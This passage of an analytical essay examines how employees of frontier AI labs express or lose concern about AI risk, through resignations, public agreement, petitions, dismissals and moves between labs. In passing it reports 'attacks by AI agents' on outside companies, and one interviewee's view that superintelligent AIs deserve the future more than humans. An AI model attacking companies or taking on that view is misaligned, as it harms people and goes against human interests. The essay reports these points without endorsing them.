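This looks more like learning than a change of values. Coxon had deferred to others on strategy because he believed somebody was dealing with it, and he stopped when a senior person told him nobody was. His earlier self would probably have accepted that as a good reason for stopping. But he was describing his 2023 views from memory, after a very public resignation.

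Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic may also have made him more afraid. In his resignation post, which TechSpot quotes, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that people at Anthropic understood those stakes well. Four months among people who often discuss human extinction could strengthen someone's concern, just as other colleagues could weaken it. If that happened, Coxon took on his colleagues' fears but rejected Anthropic's conclusion that it had to build superintelligence before somebody less responsible did.

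The post accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. The post did not claim that this work was fake. Coxon left the industry altogether. He also thought that recent attacks by AI agents had made agreements between American labs to slow down more feasible (The Washington Times, 2026).

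Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon had revealed no private information or specific wrongdoing. The post is therefore weak evidence of what either company did, but better evidence of what Coxon believed, because he gave up his career in the industry over it.

More than 100 million people viewed the post within days. Leike's very similar post in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about one million in its first two days. The argument was not new, so Fortune (2026) suggests that the public had become more willing to listen. If so, the effect of a resignation depends heavily on when it happens, and a researcher deciding whether to leave can't easily predict that effect.

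### What Hubinger's agreement did

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and kept his job. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also agreed, speaking only for himself. Concern extended beyond Anthropic and beyond safety staff. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had written hours before Coxon's post that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

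Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, juniors who defer to senior colleagues at Anthropic will tend to become more worried about extinction. The pattern doesn't mean that working there makes people worried, since Anthropic's founders and early recruits joined partly because they feared AI and have had the longest to reach senior positions.

Hubinger's reply probably made it less risky for others to speak. Suppose a junior researcher's job is worth $1 million more to her than the next best one, and she thinks she has a 10% chance of losing it if she criticises the company. Her expected loss from speaking is $100,000. If she sees a senior colleague say the same thing without being punished and lowers her estimate to 2%, her expected loss falls to $20,000.

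She should not lower it too far, though. Anthropic would find Hubinger much harder to replace, and he had praised the company's efforts while criticizing it. A junior who repeated only the criticism would be taking a bigger risk.

A senior person's honesty about the risks can also make it easier for others to keep working at the lab. When the head of alignment science says that the technology could kill everyone and then goes back to work, his juniors may conclude that the belief and the job are compatible. Bliss's law students called themselves sellouts and still took the jobs. Coxon told New York Magazine that people at the lab could politely tell one another that they were about to destroy the world, and then end the video call.

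Stanciuc is more sympathetic and sees Hubinger as someone who finds the case for staying good enough and admits the danger openly. The post fits either view. It would be easier to choose between them if Hubinger had written down earlier what would make him leave.

Agreement among insiders may also be less independent than it looks. The day after Hubinger's post, Mikita Balesni of OpenAI also put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Joe Carlsmith had given at least 10% for a similar catastrophe before joining Anthropic. Each of them may have reached this estimate alone, but people also pick up round numbers like 10% from one another.

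### Changes that employees helped to bring about

Other employees stayed in their jobs and tried to influence their companies' policies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article from October, describes a small group of elite researchers who challenged executives and complicated the labs' dealings with Washington.

In the clearest case, OpenAI employees criticised a $25 million donation by the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. The money went to Leading the Future, a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. The fund said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. In June Brockman told staff that he felt terrible that the fund had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he had no plans to give more, as Stan reports in *Greg Brockman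 backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI* (2026).

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff, and Brockman's own words support this. But he may have had other doubts. The fund had expected the second donation by the end of March, and in May he said he disagreed with some of its spending.

The employees' success was also limited, because the fund kept the first $25 million and had another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In October, The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) pointed out that Brockman had signed a safety accord while his money supported opponents of state AI rules. A group of OpenAI employees had pledged in July to give more than $200,000 to a rival fund, less than 1% of what Brockman gave.

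Employees also told Axios that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill requiring independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. People close to the labs told Curi that the shift happened because executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. One critic close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which supports the employees' claim because the critic had no wish to flatter them.

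More than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed a petition called "pacing the frontier". This is apparently the July letter that Nolan describes, which had over 1,300 signatures and called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Earlier, one safety researcher at a frontier lab had said it would be a shock if even 50 lab employees publicly asked for everyone to be shut down. The letter asked for much less than that, but the number of signatures suggests that many people had underestimated how worried their colleagues were.

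In September Dario Amodei called for slower progress in an essay whose title echoed the petition's name. The petition may have influenced him, or he and the signatories may have been reacting to the same events, such as the attacks on outside companies that AI agents had begun that summer. Drafts from before July would help show whether the petition changed his position or supported one he already held.

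### Why scarce skills give leverage

Labs find it hard to ignore researchers they can't replace. Curi reports that competition for talent has pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best people. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab could lose its lead in the time it takes to replace a key researcher.

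Most juniors have no such power. MATS had more than 17 applicants for every place it offered in summer 2026, and a lab that loses a recent graduate can usually find another. A junior also depends more on her current seniors for references. She can sign a petition at little risk because so many others have signed, but her signature alone gives an executive little reason to act. Many juniors may say nothing, as the survey of what juniors hide from their research leads assumes.

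Senior researchers can use their leverage for any purpose. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, they also bargain for computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to choose their own methods. If a lab most wanted to keep researchers who cared mainly about making models more capable, the same scarcity of talent would push its policies away from safety.

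This leverage may not last. Some researchers told Axios that their skills could lose value as AI takes over more of the work of building new models. Someone who plans to stay quiet until a crisis and then threaten to resign may find that the threat no longer matters.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

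OpenAI did not name the three employees it fired, but the Journal identified them as Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. All three had recently written about AI safety on social media. On 11 September, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

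OpenAI may have acted for the reason it gave. Any lab has secrets to protect, and OpenAI had tolerated the researchers' posts for weeks. But a company can also enforce its rules more strictly against critics. To judge whether OpenAI did so, one would need to know how it had treated less outspoken employees who broke the same rules, and it has not published that information.

The dismissals could discourage criticism even if they had nothing to do with the researchers' opinions. A junior colleague sees only that three people spoke out and then lost their jobs. If she raises her estimate of the risk of speaking out from 2% back to 10%, Hubinger's example no longer reassures her.

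### Moves between rival labs

Several dissenters left one frontier lab for another. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, some of them on the Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. Both companies kept building more capable models, but Wu told New York Magazine that they justified themselves differently. He said OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and so played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed to believe that its rivals were irresponsible.

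Such moves can make both companies look as if they are drifting. Suppose OpenAI has ten safety researchers, five who rate their concern at 6 out of 10 and five at 4, and Anthropic has ten who all rate theirs at 8. If the five more worried OpenAI researchers move to Anthropic, the average falls from 5 to 4 at OpenAI and from 8 to about 7.3 at Anthropic, although nobody has become less concerned.

A researcher's move between labs is also weak evidence of their reasons. Some researchers change labs for higher pay or for shares ahead of a stock market listing. A source told Axios that Amodei was worried about new recruits joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

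### What resignations and petitions leave out

These cases disprove the idea that working at a frontier lab always erodes concern. They can't show how often it does, because people who resign in protest usually explain why, while people who gradually stop worrying have no reason to announce it. For example, suppose two labs each have 200 safety researchers. At one, 100 slowly stop caring and ten grow more worried, while at the other, ten stop caring and 100 grow more worried. If five of the worried researchers at each lab resigned and each published a letter, outsiders would see five letters from each lab and couldn't tell which was which.

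Silence isn't evidence of drift either. Some safety researchers prefer to argue inside the company because they fear that executives would see public critics as troublemakers and stop listening to them. Coxon suggested that people also stay because watching the next model being trained makes them feel less powerless. Others may be bound by exit agreements or dislike attention.

Petitions include people who stay, but people can sign because of pressure as well as belief. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned. Anyone who refused would have stood out, and many employees had shares whose value depended on the company's survival. The pressure was less one-sided for the 2026 petition, since signing it could annoy an employer, but employees whose friends had all signed may still have found it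 hard to refuse.

Confidential interviews can reach some of the people who never sign public statements or resign. The journalist Jasmine Sun has conducted many with AI researchers, and discussed them on a podcast that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up. One person Sun met thought that superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans did. Sun doesn't think most people at the labs believe this. But someone who joined a lab to protect humanity and later came to believe it would have drifted a long way, and might never say so in public.
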